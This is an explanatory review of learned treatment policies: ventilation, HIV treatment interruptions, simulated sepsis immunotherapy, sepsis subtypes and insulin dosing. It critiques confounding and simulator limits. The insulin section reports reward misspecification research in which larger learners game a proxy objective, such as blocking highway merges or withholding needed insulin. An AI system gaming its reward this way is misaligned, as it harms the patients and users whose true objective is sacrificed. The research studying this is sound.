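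Volkers and colleagues added penalties for disagreeing with doctors. This made the policies easier to evaluate, but none consistently outperformed the doctors. One penalty was designed to produce a large effective sample size, and it did so without making the policy any more like the doctors', so a large effective sample size is less reassuring when a policy has been trained to maximize it.

Yu and colleagues try to be cautious only where needed by multiplying the penalty by a factor that grows with the network's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by how much one of the network's outputs varies over the patient's recent history. This variation could be high simply because a patient's condition is changing quickly, even if the records contain many similar patients. Their policy did better than earlier methods on 98 "digital twins", computer models of the heart and lungs calibrated with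 data from patients in Aachen. Such models can calculate how untried settings affect pressures and blood gases, which hospital records can't show, but they are much less able to show whether a patient will survive.

### VentPilot

In October 2026, a team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published a system called VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on similar methods, describes the study. VentPilot learns from past records and takes account of intensive care doctors' preferences. The study included 4,296 adults, with 3,002 for development, 283 for testing in Seoul and 1,011 for testing at Mayo Clinic.

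In the main results, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic, after weighting to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Ventilator-free days are usually the days in the first month that a patient is alive and off the ventilator. VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors in fitted Q-evaluation.

None of these patients had been assigned to follow VentPilot's advice, so this is an association with the same weakness as the AI Clinician's dose-matching analysis. Weighting can't correct for differences between patients that the records don't capture. If a patient is getting worse in a way that isn't recorded, the doctor may raise the pressure above VentPilot's advice, and the patient may need the ventilator for weeks whatever the settings.

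The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In the 2000 trial, halving the tidal volume raised the average number of ventilator-free days from 10 to 12. For the effect to be real, VentPilot's advice would have to help patients more than that, at hospitals where clinicians already know about low tidal volumes. The patients were different, so this isn't impossible, but hidden differences in illness are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. According to Bihorac, VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation.

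### Testing at the bedside

Some ventilators already adjust their own settings, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials. *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients* describes INTELLiPOWER, a trial in the Netherlands and Switzerland in which each patient spent three hours on an automated mode and three on conventional ventilation, in random order. The automated mode reduced the mechanical power delivered to the lungs in patients who weren't breathing for themselves, but made no difference in the group as a whole. The mode wasn't learned from patient records, and three hours is too short to affect survival measurably.

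*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a learned policy is now running on live patient data. The policy uses conservative Q-learning, and the study is to include 530 patients in Germany, Spain and Poland. Recruitment began in May 2025 and the study should finish at the end of 2027. Doctors don't see the recommendations, so the policy can't affect treatment. The main outcome is the share of time that the doctors' ventilator settings fall within the recommended ranges.

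Theilen and colleagues set no required level of agreement and say that agreement does not measure correctness. Some agreement is also built in, because the training penalty pulls the policy towards doctors' habits. Their plan to count "missed opportunities", when doctors use a tidal volume above 8 ml/kg together with PEEP below 5, may be more useful. If the policy recommends more protective settings then, it could at least help doctors follow the existing protocol. The researchers also plan to compare deaths and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement, but this comparison will be open to the same confounding as the VentPilot result.

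## HIV and sepsis treatments learned in simulated patients

Most of the policies discussed so far were learned from hospital records, which limited them to treatments that doctors had given. A mechanistic simulator calculates a patient's response from equations or rules that describe the disease, so a learner can try any treatment, including ones that would kill a real person. Researchers can find a policy's value by running it in the simulator, as Frost and colleagues did with a diabetes simulator, so they don't need importance weights. There is also no confounding by indication, because no doctor chooses the treatments. The remaining risk is that the simulator is wrong or incomplete.

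### A learner that stops HIV drugs

HIV infects and destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. Combinations of drugs can keep the virus below detectable levels, and in the early 2000s guidelines called for taking them without a break. But the side effects were often unpleasant, and the virus could become resistant if patients missed doses.

Several groups therefore studied planned breaks in treatment, known as structured treatment interruptions. A break spares the patient some side effects. It also lets the virus return for a while, which might strengthen the immune response much as a vaccine does. *Autovaccination revisited* (Parker, Edgar and Goulder, 2025) traces this hope to a patient in Berlin whose doctors reported the case in 1999. The virus came back during the first break but not the second, and it stayed suppressed through two years without drugs.

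*Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (Ernst, Stan and colleagues, 2006) tested whether reinforcement learning could find a good schedule of breaks from treatment. It simulated patients using differential equations from *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV*, by Adams, Banks and colleagues. The equations track six quantities: healthy and infected CD4 cells, healthy and infected macrophages (another type of immune cell), free virus, and the killer T cells that destroy infected cells. In this model, an infected patient who takes no drugs can settle into either of two stable states.

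| Per millilitre | Unhealthy state | Healthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy CD4 cells | 163,573 | 967,839 |
| Infected cells of both types | 11,991 | 82 |
| Free virus | 63,919 | 415 |
| Killer cells | 24 | 353,108 |

Adding a single virus particle per millilitre to an uninfected patient eventually leads to the unhealthy state. The aim of treatment is to move the patient into the healthy state, where the immune system controls the virus without help.

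Every five days, the learner could give both drugs, either one alone, or neither. One drug was a reverse transcriptase inhibitor, which stops the virus from infecting new cells, and the other was a protease inhibitor, which makes new virus particles harmless. Instead of maximizing a reward, the learner minimized a cost:

cost = 0.1V + 20,000ε₁² + 2,000ε₂² − 1,000E

Here V is the amount of virus and E is the number of killer cells. ε₁ is 0.7 when the patient takes the first drug and 0 otherwise. ε₂ is 0.3 when the patient takes the second drug and 0 otherwise.

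The first 30 simulated patients started in the unhealthy state and got a random choice of drugs every five days for 1,000 days. No hospital could do this to real people. Ernst and colleagues then learned a policy by fitted Q-iteration, the method behind the OVISS vasopressin rule. The next 30 patients followed that policy 85% of the time and got random drugs otherwise. After ten rounds, the data contained 60,000 recorded steps from 300 patients.

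The final policy gave drugs for about 380 days, with some breaks, and then stopped both drugs for good. The simulated patient reached the healthy state, with more CD4 cells and less virus than under continuous treatment or no treatment. Adams and colleagues had already found, working directly from the simulator's equations, that interruptions could lead to lasting control of the virus. The learner succeeded without access to those equations, which is good evidence for the method, but the benefit of taking breaks was already built into the simulator.

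### Why breaks work in the equations

The key is how killer cells multiply. If I is the number of infected cells per millilitre, the killer cells' daily growth rate, apart from a small constant supply of new ones, is

0.3 I/(I + 100) − 0.25 I/(I + 500) − 0.1

The first term is the stimulation by infected cells, the second is the damage that a heavy infection does to the immune response, and the third is the natural death of killer cells. With no infected cells, the killer cells decline by 10% a day. With 300 infected cells they increase by about 3% a day, and with 12,000, as in the unhealthy state, they decline by about 4%. They increase only when there are between about 82 and 1,218 infected cells, the two values at which the rate is zero.

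Full treatment soon pushes the number of infected cells below this range, and no treatment leaves it far above. Switching the drugs on and off can keep the number inside the range until there are enough killer cells to control the virus without the drugs. The number of killer cells grows by at most about 3.1% a day, so going from 24 to 353,108 takes at least nine months, which is consistent with a treatment lasting 380 days.

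Continuous therapy did badly in the comparison partly because the simulated drugs are weak. The first drug blocks 70% of new infections of CD4 cells, and the second makes only 30% of new virus harmless. When both are given continuously, the equations have a stable state with about 12,000 copies of virus per millilitre. Real drugs suppressed the virus much better. In a large trial published the same year, patients assigned to continuous therapy spent 72% of the time at 400 copies per millilitre or fewer.

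The cost function also gives killer cells far more weight than anything else. Giving both drugs adds 9,980 to the cost of a step, and ten extra killer cells per millilitre cancel that. In the healthy state, the virus adds 42 and the killer cells subtract 353 million. Minimising the cost therefore meant producing as many killer cells as possible, which assumes that a patient who has them is well.

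### The SMART trial

*CD4+ Count-Guided Interruption of Antiretroviral Treatment* (SMART Study Group, 2006) reports the large trial, SMART, which randomly assigned 5,472 people with CD4 counts above 350 per cubic millimetre to continuous therapy or planned interruptions. Each person in the interruption group stayed off the drugs until their count fell below 250, took them until it rose above 350, and then stopped again. This group took the drugs 33% of the time on average, compared with 94% in the continuous group.

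The trial's monitoring board recommended ending enrolment in January 2006 because interruption was putting patients at risk. Average follow-up was 16 months.

| | Interrupted (2,720 people) | Continuous (2,752 people) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic disease or death | 120 | 47 | 2.6 (1.9–3.7) |
| Serious opportunistic disease | 13 | 2 | 6.6 (1.5–29.1) |
| Death from any cause | 55 | 30 | 1.8 (1.2–2.9) |
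| Major heart, kidney or liver disease | 65 | 39 | 1.7 (1.1–2.5) |

Opportunistic diseases are infections and cancers that take hold when the immune system is weak. The first row corresponds to 3.3 events per 100 people per year with interruptions and 1.3 without.

Opportunistic diseases, the kind people associate with AIDS, caused 8% of the deaths. Cancers not associated with AIDS killed 11 people in the interruption group and 5 in the continuous group, and cardiovascular disease killed 7 and 4. These numbers are small, and the cause of death was unknown for another 15 people in the interruption group and 3 in the continuous group. But the investigators had expected interruptions to reduce cardiovascular disease by 15%, because they thought the drugs were harming the heart, and the trial found an increase.

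Kuller, Tracy and colleagues (2008), in *Inflammatory and Coagulation Biomarkers and Mortality in Patients with HIV Infection*, looked for an explanation in stored blood samples from the trial. After one month, IL-6, a marker of inflammation, had risen by 30% in the interruption group and not at all in the continuous group. D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, had risen by 16% in the interruption group and 5% in the continuous group. Patients with high levels of either marker when they joined the trial were much more likely to die. Other illnesses could partly explain that link, but they are less likely to explain the rise after stopping the drugs, because patients were assigned at random to stop or continue.

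The equations that Ernst and colleagues used have no variable for inflammation, clotting, the heart, the kidneys or cancer. In their cost function, a drug-free period avoids the penalty for drug use, and it can do harm only by raising the amount of virus or reducing the number of killer cells. They do discuss the difficulties of moving to real patients: patients differ, data are unreliable, the cost function is hard to choose, and infected and healthy CD4 cells cannot be counted separately. They do not consider that breaks in treatment might cause heart attacks. The specialists who designed SMART had not considered this either, so the gap was in medical knowledge as much as in the simulation.

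### What SMART implies for the learned schedule

SMART did not test the learned policy. The SMART rule depended mainly on CD4 counts, and the first break from treatment lasted a median of 16.8 months. The learned policy used six measurements, could change the drugs every five days, and aimed to build up immunity before stopping treatment permanently. Patients in SMART had a median CD4 count of 597, while the simulated patients started below 200, where the SMART rule would have kept them on the drugs.

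The trial does not rule out a better schedule. When the investigators adjusted for each patient's latest CD4 count and virus level, the hazard ratio for opportunistic disease or death fell from 2.6 to 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1). Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from low CD4 counts and high virus levels, which the learned schedule is supposed to prevent. NEJM Clinician also acknowledged at the time that different rules for stopping and restarting treatment might work.

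That defence depends on the immune system controlling the virus once the drugs stop. If it doesn't, the patient is off treatment while the virus multiplies, much like the people in SMART's interruption group.

### Trials of the mechanism itself

*A Prospective Trial of Structured Treatment Interruptions in Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Fagard, Oxenius and colleagues, 2003) was an earlier and closer test of the mechanism. In it, 133 Swiss and Spanish patients went through four cycles of two weeks off the drugs and eight weeks on, then stopped taking them. After 12 weeks without drugs, 17% had fewer than 5,000 copies of virus per millilitre and had kept to the schedule. At week 96, the figure was 8%. The trial had no control group, but about 14% of the patients had been below 5,000 copies before they ever took the drugs, so the breaks may have had no benefit.

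As the equations predict, the median number of HIV-specific killer cells rose, from 343 per million lymphocytes to 1,930. But patients with more of these cells tended to control the virus less well. The essay *Reconsidering Early HIV Treatment and Supervised Treatment Interruptions* explains that the increase was probably a reaction to having more virus. Other studies found that during breaks in treatment, the virus preferentially infected the CD4 cells that recognize HIV. For patients like these, a cost function that subtracts 1,000 for every killer cell would reward a sign of poorer control of the virus.

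*Treatment Interruptions in Chronic HIV Infection* (2004) reports a small randomised trial with a similarly disappointing result. Montaner and colleagues assigned 42 people to either 40 weeks of continuous therapy or therapy with three breaks of two, four and six weeks. Everyone then stopped treatment. The virus returned after a median of four weeks in the continuous group and five weeks in the group that had taken breaks.

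Both trials used fixed schedules, and a policy that responds to each patient's measurements might do better. Some evidence from other settings also supports the mechanism. Parker and colleagues describe an experiment in which six monkeys had three cycles of three weeks on treatment and three weeks off. All six came to control the monkey version of the virus, while none of six did after a single long break. Small studies of people who began treatment soon after infection were also encouraging. But most studies of people who began later found no improvement, and the simulated patients resemble that group because they started with an established infection. Current drugs also have few side effects and usually come as one pill a day, so there is less to gain from a break than in 2006.

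### Twelve immune signals in simulated sepsis

The HIV learner chose between drugs that doctors already used. For sepsis, another group had a learner design treatments that nobody had ever given. These treatments targeted cytokines, small proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. Cytokines can drive the damaging immune response in sepsis, but trials of drugs that act on them had enrolled more than 30,000 sepsis patients, and none of the drugs had worked.

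In *Precision medicine as a control problem*, Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018) suspected that a fixed dose aimed at a single cytokine was too simple. They used an agent-based model, which simulates individual cells instead of solving equations for their totals. Cells on a 101-by-101 grid release cytokines, move, fight bacteria and die according to programmed rules. A simulated patient dies if tissue damage exceeds 80%, and recovers if damage and infection both nearly disappear.

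At each step the learner received 21 totals, such as the amount of each cytokine and the number of each type of cell, and adjusted 12 cytokines at once. A setting of −1 cut a cytokine to a tenth of the amount the cells would otherwise have produced, 0 left it unchanged, and +1 added 9 units. Even five settings per cytokine would give 244 million combinations, too many to compare one by one, so the researchers used two neural networks, one to choose the settings and the other to estimate their Q-value. The reward was +250 for recovery and −250 for death, with smaller adjustments for changes in tissue damage and for the amount of drug.

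The learner trained on one type of patient, 46% of whom died without cytokine treatment. Petersen and colleagues then tested the policy on 500 other types, running each 50 times. Overall mortality fell from 46.0% to 0.8% (the abstract gives the starting figure as 49%). Nobody died in 460 of the types, and the policy didn't raise mortality in any of the 500. The published version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Simulation as a Path Toward Precision Medicine*, describes the comparison treatment as antibiotics alone.

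A treatment that nearly abolished deaths from sepsis would be among the greatest advances in intensive care, so believing this result requires strong evidence that the simulator is accurate. The 500 patient types differ in five settings, such as the size of the initial injury and the patient's resilience, but they all follow the same rules. The test therefore shows that the policy works for different patients in this model, but not whether the model's rules match human biology.

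The model has some support from earlier simulated trials, which reproduced the failure of real single-cytokine drugs. *Examining the controllability of sepsis using genetic algorithms on an agent-based model* (Cockrell and An, 2018) used the model to explain why changing one or a few cytokines at a few moments is unlikely to help. But a model in which no drug ever worked would have reproduced the drugs' failures equally well, and nobody could check whether this one would predict a success, because there had been none. Petersen and colleagues point out that the policy lets the inflammatory cytokine IL-1 act early, while it helps clear the infection, and suppresses it later. This makes medical sense, but as with the sepsis doses, a plausible explanation is easy to find once the policy is known.

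The larger gap is that the model leaves out side effects that real drugs have. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge this, and it is part of the reason they penalized the learner for each adjustment. The penalty is the same for all 12 cytokines, so it favours smaller doses in general but can't steer the learner away from, for example, a drug that damages the liver. The HIV cost function also penalized drug use, but in SMART much of the harm came from going without drugs.

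Later work has made the task more realistic, though still in simulated patients. Cockrell, Larie and An (2022), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, used immune drugs that already exist. *AI discovery of multi-modal immunomodulatory control of sepsis* reports that simulated mortality fell from 85% to 12% in infections that antibiotics can't treat.

### MedGym and the harms a simulator can show

A newer approach starts with simplified equations and uses patient records to correct them. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind for comparing treatment policies. Its sepsis version has six physiological variables and three treatments that the learner can adjust continuously. A neural network learns what the equations miss from the Boston records, and the researchers train a separate simulator for each patient.

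This should help where the equations are too simple, but it can bring back confounding by indication. One patient's records also cover only the responses to treatments that patient received, so the predicted response to any other treatment still depends on the equations or on extrapolation. MedGym tests policies in the same kind of simulator it offers for training, so a high score may not carry over to real patients.

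MedGym is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a learner benefits from choosing when to change a treatment. It also reports safety separately from effectiveness, which would have been a good precaution in the HIV work. But checking that a policy agrees with a mechanism tests it only for the harms that the mechanism covers. MedGym's sepsis version measures effectiveness with an approximation of the SOFA score and safety with blood lactate. A policy that gave enough vasopressor to injure a patient's fingers would lose some points for using a lot of the drug, but neither measure is designed to detect the injury.

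## Sepsis subtypes found by clustering

Clustering does not maximise a reward, but it can still lead to unfamiliar treatment if researchers reanalyse a completed trial and find that a drug worked in one group of patients but not in another. Assigning a treatment to each group is then a simple policy. Sepsis is an obvious condition to try this on because many different infections can cause it, and many drugs have failed in trials that enrolled all kinds of patients together.

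### Four groups of patients

*Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis* (Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) looked for subtypes in 20,189 cases of sepsis from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. The study used 29 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs and blood tests, and took the most abnormal value from the first six hours after arrival. It put skewed variables on a logarithmic scale and filled in missing values with statistical estimates.

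Because k-means groups vary from run to run, Seymour and colleagues used consensus k-means, which repeats the clustering on many random samples of the patients and calculates, for each pair of patients i and j,

M(i, j) = runs that put i and j in the same group / runs that include both

If two patients appear together in 80 runs and share a group in 72 of them, M is 0.9. The final groups consist of patients who are usually clustered together. The team chose four groups because a fifth or sixth added little.

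| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 33% | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| Typical features | Few abnormal tests | Older, chronic illness, poor kidney function | Inflammation, poor lung function | Low blood pressure, liver damage |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Mean SOFA score | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Deaths within 28 days, 2010–2012 | 5% | 13% | 24% | 40% |
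| Deaths within 28 days, 2013–2014 | 9% | 11% | 9% | 29% |

The groups differed in more than severity, since beta patients had worse kidney function than delta patients but much lower mortality. They also differed in levels of substances that the clustering had not used. Median IL-6, an inflammation marker, was three to eight times as high in delta as in alpha.

The last row of the table comes from 43,086 later cases at the same hospitals, which the team clustered again from scratch. The four new groups had similar features to the original ones, but mortality in gamma was 9% instead of 24%, no higher than in alpha. Seymour and colleagues suggest that cohorts may differ in their definition of sepsis, their demographics or the amount of organ failure, but that doesn't explain much here, because the definition was the same for both cohorts and their ages and SOFA scores were similar.

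### Old trials with a new mix of patients

Seymour and colleagues then assigned 4,737 patients from three completed trials to the subtype with the nearest centre. They simulated new versions of each trial by drawing its patients at random, allowing repeats, and changing only the share of each subtype. They ran each simulation 10,000 times.

| Trial and treatment | Results with the original mix | Results with a changed mix |
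|---|---|---|
| ProCESS: early goal-directed therapy | 0% benefit, 85% no difference, 15% harm | Mostly alpha: 35% benefit. Half delta: over 60% harm |
| ACCESS: eritoran | 0% benefit, 91% no difference, 9% harm | Delta raised from 14% to 44%: 29% harm |
| PROWESS: activated protein C | 82% benefit | Mostly alpha: 50% no difference |

Early goal-directed therapy is a package of early treatments for septic shock, including fluids and vasopressors, given to reach set targets. A policy based on the first row would recommend the package for the mildest group and advise against it for patients with low blood pressure and high lactate. This is surprising because many doctors would want to treat those patients most intensively.

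But drawing the same patients repeatedly adds no information about them. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and 40% of delta patients die with or without it. In a trial with 100 treated and 100 untreated delta patients, 45 of the treated and 35 of the untreated happen to die. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance in about one such trial in seven. If researchers then draw simulated trials of 1,000 patients from these 200, about 90% of the simulations will show significant harm, even though the treatment has no effect.

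An interaction test is a better check. It evaluates whether separate treatment effects for each subtype fit the data better than one effect for everyone. The test was significant in ProCESS but not in the other two trials. Seymour and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and they call the findings exploratory.

They also changed the mix of patients in ProCESS by severity score instead of subtype, and the results changed less. The subtypes may therefore capture something about treatment that severity misses, although a chance difference between subtypes could have the same effect.

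### Variables, scales and the number of groups

K-means groups patients who are close together, and "close" depends on the units. Take three patients:

- Patient A is 60 and has a lactate of 2.
- Patient B is 62 and has a lactate of 8.
- Patient C is 75 and has a lactate of 2.

In raw units, A is 6.3 from B and 15 from C, so A is grouped with B. Researchers usually divide each variable by its standard deviation, which in the Pennsylvania data was 17 years for age and 3.2 for lactate. A is then 1.9 from B and 0.9 from C, so A is grouped with C. Neither calculation uses information about what caused the illness.

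The choice of variables also affects how much each aspect of the illness counts in the clustering. Seymour and colleagues included two liver enzymes that tend to rise together, so liver damage counts roughly twice. They got similar groups after dropping one of the enzymes and several other variables, which is reassuring.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* reweighted variables more deliberately. It used clusters as the states of a learned policy. With ordinary scaling, patients with and without septic shock often shared a state even though doctors had given them very different doses of vasopressor. The researchers then weighted each variable by how closely it tracked treatments and outcomes, and patients in the same state had then received more similar doses. That grouping suits a dosing policy better, but it isn't necessarily closer to the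 biology.

K-means also returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if patients vary smoothly with no gaps between them. One measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each patient it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to patients in the same group and b the average distance to those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they run into each other. *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, a Chinese study, tried two to eight groups and got scores between 0.12 and 0.26. It chose three groups, which scored 0.26, so a typical patient was only about a quarter closer to their own group than to the next one.

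Some researchers choose a clustering method by its results. *Explainable AI unravels sepsis heterogeneity via coagulation-inflammation profiles for prognosis and stratification* adopted the method whose groups differed most in mortality. Its two groups had average death rates of 22% and 28%, but this difference is poor evidence that the groups are distinct diseases, because the method was chosen for producing the largest difference.

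### Replication and rival schemes

The subtypes replicate best in tests that start from the published group centres. In *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes*, Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) assigned 549 new patients at 12 Pennsylvania hospitals to the nearest centre and found 27% in alpha and 25% in beta, close to the original shares. This test is easy to pass because every patient has a nearest centre whether or not the groups are real.

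*Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* took the harder approach of clustering new patients from scratch. It again found four groups and paired them with the American ones. Delta matched best, with a distance of 2.87, and gamma matched worst, at 6.34. Gamma was also the group whose mortality had changed so much in Pennsylvania.

Patients often change subtype within days. In *Clinical Subtype Trajectories in Sepsis Patients Admitted to the ICU*, Slim, van Amstel and colleagues (2024) sorted intensive care patients in the Netherlands and Boston into the four subtypes. Among those still in intensive care on day 2, 40% of the Dutch patients and 43% of the Boston patients had changed subtype. The two liver enzymes influenced these changes most. Some of the changes probably reflect real recovery or decline. Among Dutch patients, 23% of those who moved from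 delta to gamma died within 30 days, compared with 40% of those who stayed in delta. Other changes may have occurred because a patient was near the boundary between subtypes and their blood tests shifted slightly. Either way, a treatment chosen by subtype on arrival might be wrong two days later.

The mix of subtypes also varied. In the Netherlands, 9% of patients were alpha or beta, compared with 44% in Boston. The Dutch patients had much higher SOFA scores, which could explain much of the difference.

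*Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews further problems. When researchers added information about the infecting microbes to the Pennsylvania variables, nearly half of the patients changed subtype. The four subtypes showed limited agreement with three other schemes based on inflammatory markers or gene activity. In Uganda, groups based on gene activity agreed poorly with groups based on proteins. In another analysis, early goal-directed therapy harmed typical delta patients but not those near the edge of the group.

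Newer papers propose further schemes. *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation* describes four subtypes based on patterns that a model had learned from patients' records. These patterns gave more consistent groups than the raw measurements did. *Subphenotyping sepsis based on organ interaction trajectory* describes three subtypes, and *Lactate trajectories and outcomes in patients with sepsis* describes five.

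Clustering schemes can group patients differently and still be useful, just as it can be useful to sort people by age or by blood type. But schemes that disagree can't all be dividing sepsis into its underlying diseases. *Aiming for precision* explains that researchers reserve the word "endotype" for a group whose members share a biological mechanism. Similar measurements alone don't establish an endotype, because two patients can have the same low blood pressure and high lactate, one from an overactive immune response and the other from a failing heart.

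### Vital signs and the choice of fluid

A subtype that predicts who benefits from a treatment is useful even if its mechanism is unknown. The best way to test for this with existing data is to assign the patients of a randomised trial to subtypes using measurements taken before treatment, then compare the treatments within each subtype. Because the treatments were randomised, this avoids confounding by indication.

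Bhavani, Semler and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of novel sepsis subphenotypes using trajectories of vital signs*, tried this with a scheme that needs no blood tests. They used temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure from the first eight hours in hospital for 12,473 patients with suspected infection. Their method describes each group by a set of curves, such as

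temperature = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t²

where t is the time since arrival. It then assigns each patient to the group whose curves fit best. Groups A and B had high temperatures and fast heart rates, with low blood pressure in A and high blood pressure in B. Groups C and D were cooler with slower hearts, and D had the lowest blood pressure of all.

The team sorted 834 sepsis patients from SMART into these groups. SMART, a trial of intravenous fluids at Vanderbilt University (unrelated to the HIV trial of the same name), compared saline with balanced crystalloids, which are salt solutions closer in composition to blood. The team used only vital signs taken before patients received the trial fluid, so the fluid could not affect a patient's group.

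| Group | Patients | Deaths within 30 days | Odds ratio for death, balanced fluid against saline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 319 | 21% | 0.75 (0.40–1.39) |
| B | 93 | 14% | 2.60 (0.54–12.53) |
| C | 100 | 22% | 0.60 (0.21–1.76) |
| D | 322 | 28% | 0.39 (0.23–0.67) |

The interaction test gave p = 0.03. This is much better evidence than a comparison of doctors' choices, but there are reasons to doubt it. If about half of Group D got each fluid, an odds ratio of 0.39 implies that roughly 37% died with saline and 19% with balanced fluid, a difference of one life for every five or six patients. Few treatments in intensive care have an effect that large, and it would be remarkable for a change of salt solution to have one.

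The number of similar analyses is another reason for caution. Bhavani and colleagues list earlier studies that divided patients from three other sepsis trials into two to six subtypes and found no difference in treatment effect between them. If ten teams each test a different set of subtypes, and all the subtypes respond equally to treatment, there is about a 40% chance that at least one team gets p below 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Significant results in small groups also tend to exaggerate the true effect, because a modest effect usually reaches significance there only when chance inflates the estimate.

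Bhavani and colleagues also simulated a trial that sorted patients as they arrived. In 607 of 1,000 simulations, the trial stopped early because of the benefit in Group D. The simulations reused the SMART patients, so they can't show whether the benefit was real.

### Trials that choose treatment by subtype

Emory University has since tested the finding on new patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE)*, a copy of the registry entry, describes software that looked for Group D patients in the emergency departments of six hospitals. When a doctor began to order saline for one of them, the system randomly assigned the patient to usual care or to an alert that recommended balanced fluid instead. The entry lists the trial as completed with 2,012 patients, but a search found no published results.

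A good result in PRECISE would support balanced fluid for Group D but would not show that the grouping matters, because the trial left out the other three groups and the odds ratios for A and C in SMART were also below 1. If balanced fluid helps most patients a little, hospitals could use it without an algorithm. However, a large trial in children with suspected septic shock gives little support for a general benefit. PECARN's *Prompt Bolus Trial* reports serious kidney problems or death in 3.4% of children on balanced fluid and 3.0% of those on saline. The trial didn't group the children by vital signs, and its results may not apply to adults.

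In ImmunoSep, the subtype-guided trial with the most encouraging results so far, Giamarellos-Bourboulis, Kotsaki and colleagues (*Precision Immunotherapy to Improve Sepsis Outcomes*, 2025) chose treatment using two known markers of immune activity rather than clustering. Patients with more than 4,420 nanograms of ferritin per millilitre of blood counted as having an overactive immune response and got anakinra, which blocks the inflammatory signal IL-1. Patients below that level whose monocytes (a type of white blood cell) each carried fewer than 5,000 HLA-DR receptors counted as having a suppressed immune system. They got interferon gamma, which stimulates immune cells. Comparison patients in both groups got a placebo.

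epocrates' *Precision immunotherapy improves early organ function in sepsis* (2025) gives the results for the 276 patients. By day 9, the SOFA score had fallen by at least 1.4 points in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of those on placebo (p = 0.002). Deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly, though a trial of this size could easily miss a worthwhile difference. CHEST Physician's *Precision immunotherapy for sepsis improves early organ dysfunction study shows* reports more anaemia with anakinra and more bleeding with interferon gamma.

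ImmunoSep had an advantage over the clustering studies because its markers gave a reason to expect each drug to help. But it didn't give anyone the drug meant for the other group, so it can't show how much matching drugs to patients contributed. More than half of the patients screened fitted neither group, and an investigator quoted in Radboudumc's *Immunotherapy works for sepsis thanks to smart patient selection* estimates that the two groups make up about a quarter of all sepsis cases. The team plans larger trials in these two groups and is looking for treatments for the remaining patients.

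## Insulin dosing, from simulator to hospital patients

Insulin lowers blood glucose within hours, and a sensor worn on the skin can measure the change every few minutes. Researchers can therefore test a learned insulin policy on patients much sooner than a sepsis policy, whose results may take 90 days to appear.

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and need to inject it. People with type 2 respond poorly to insulin, and some also need injections. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures or death within hours. The usual target range for blood glucose is 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL).

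### What the reward leaves out

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when a learner maximizes a substitute for the true objective. One of their tasks used the same kind of type 1 diabetes simulator that Frost and colleagues used to test time windows. Every five minutes, the policy chose the next insulin dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

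The substitute objective was a medical risk score that reflects the chance of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues judged the policies by the true objective, the cost of treatment, which the score ignores. The larger neural networks they trained did better on the risk score but worse on cost. This decline was gradual in the glucose task but sudden in some of their other tasks. For example, a large enough network controlling traffic learned to stop cars from joining a highway, because this raised the average speed of the cars already on it.

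Suppose a small network gives 40 units of insulin a day at $0.30 each, with a 1% daily chance of a $1,000 hospital visit. The expected cost is $22 a day. A larger network gives 60 units and halves the risk, which improves the risk score but raises the expected cost to $23. Many patients would gladly pay the extra dollar, so whether the larger network has gone wrong depends on whose objective counts. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses an extended version of the same simulator with the roles reversed. The true objective is the patient's health and the substitute prioritizes the cost of insulin, so a learner could score well by withholding insulin that the patient needs.

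Even a reward based only on glucose requires someone to decide how many episodes of high glucose are as bad as one of low glucose. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) varies one setting of a simple dosing rule, the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin should cover. If the setting is too low, patients get too much insulin and often become hypoglycaemic. Raising it too far eliminates the lows but makes high glucose more frequent.

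Another option is to infer the reward from doctors' decisions. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, used a rule to flag decisions that had immediate bad effects. They trained policies to represent good, mixed and bad decisions, then fitted a reward that ranked the policies in that order. They estimate that the resulting policy would reduce the rate of poor long-term glucose control by 12.2%, but no patient has followed it. The reward also depends on that initial rule.

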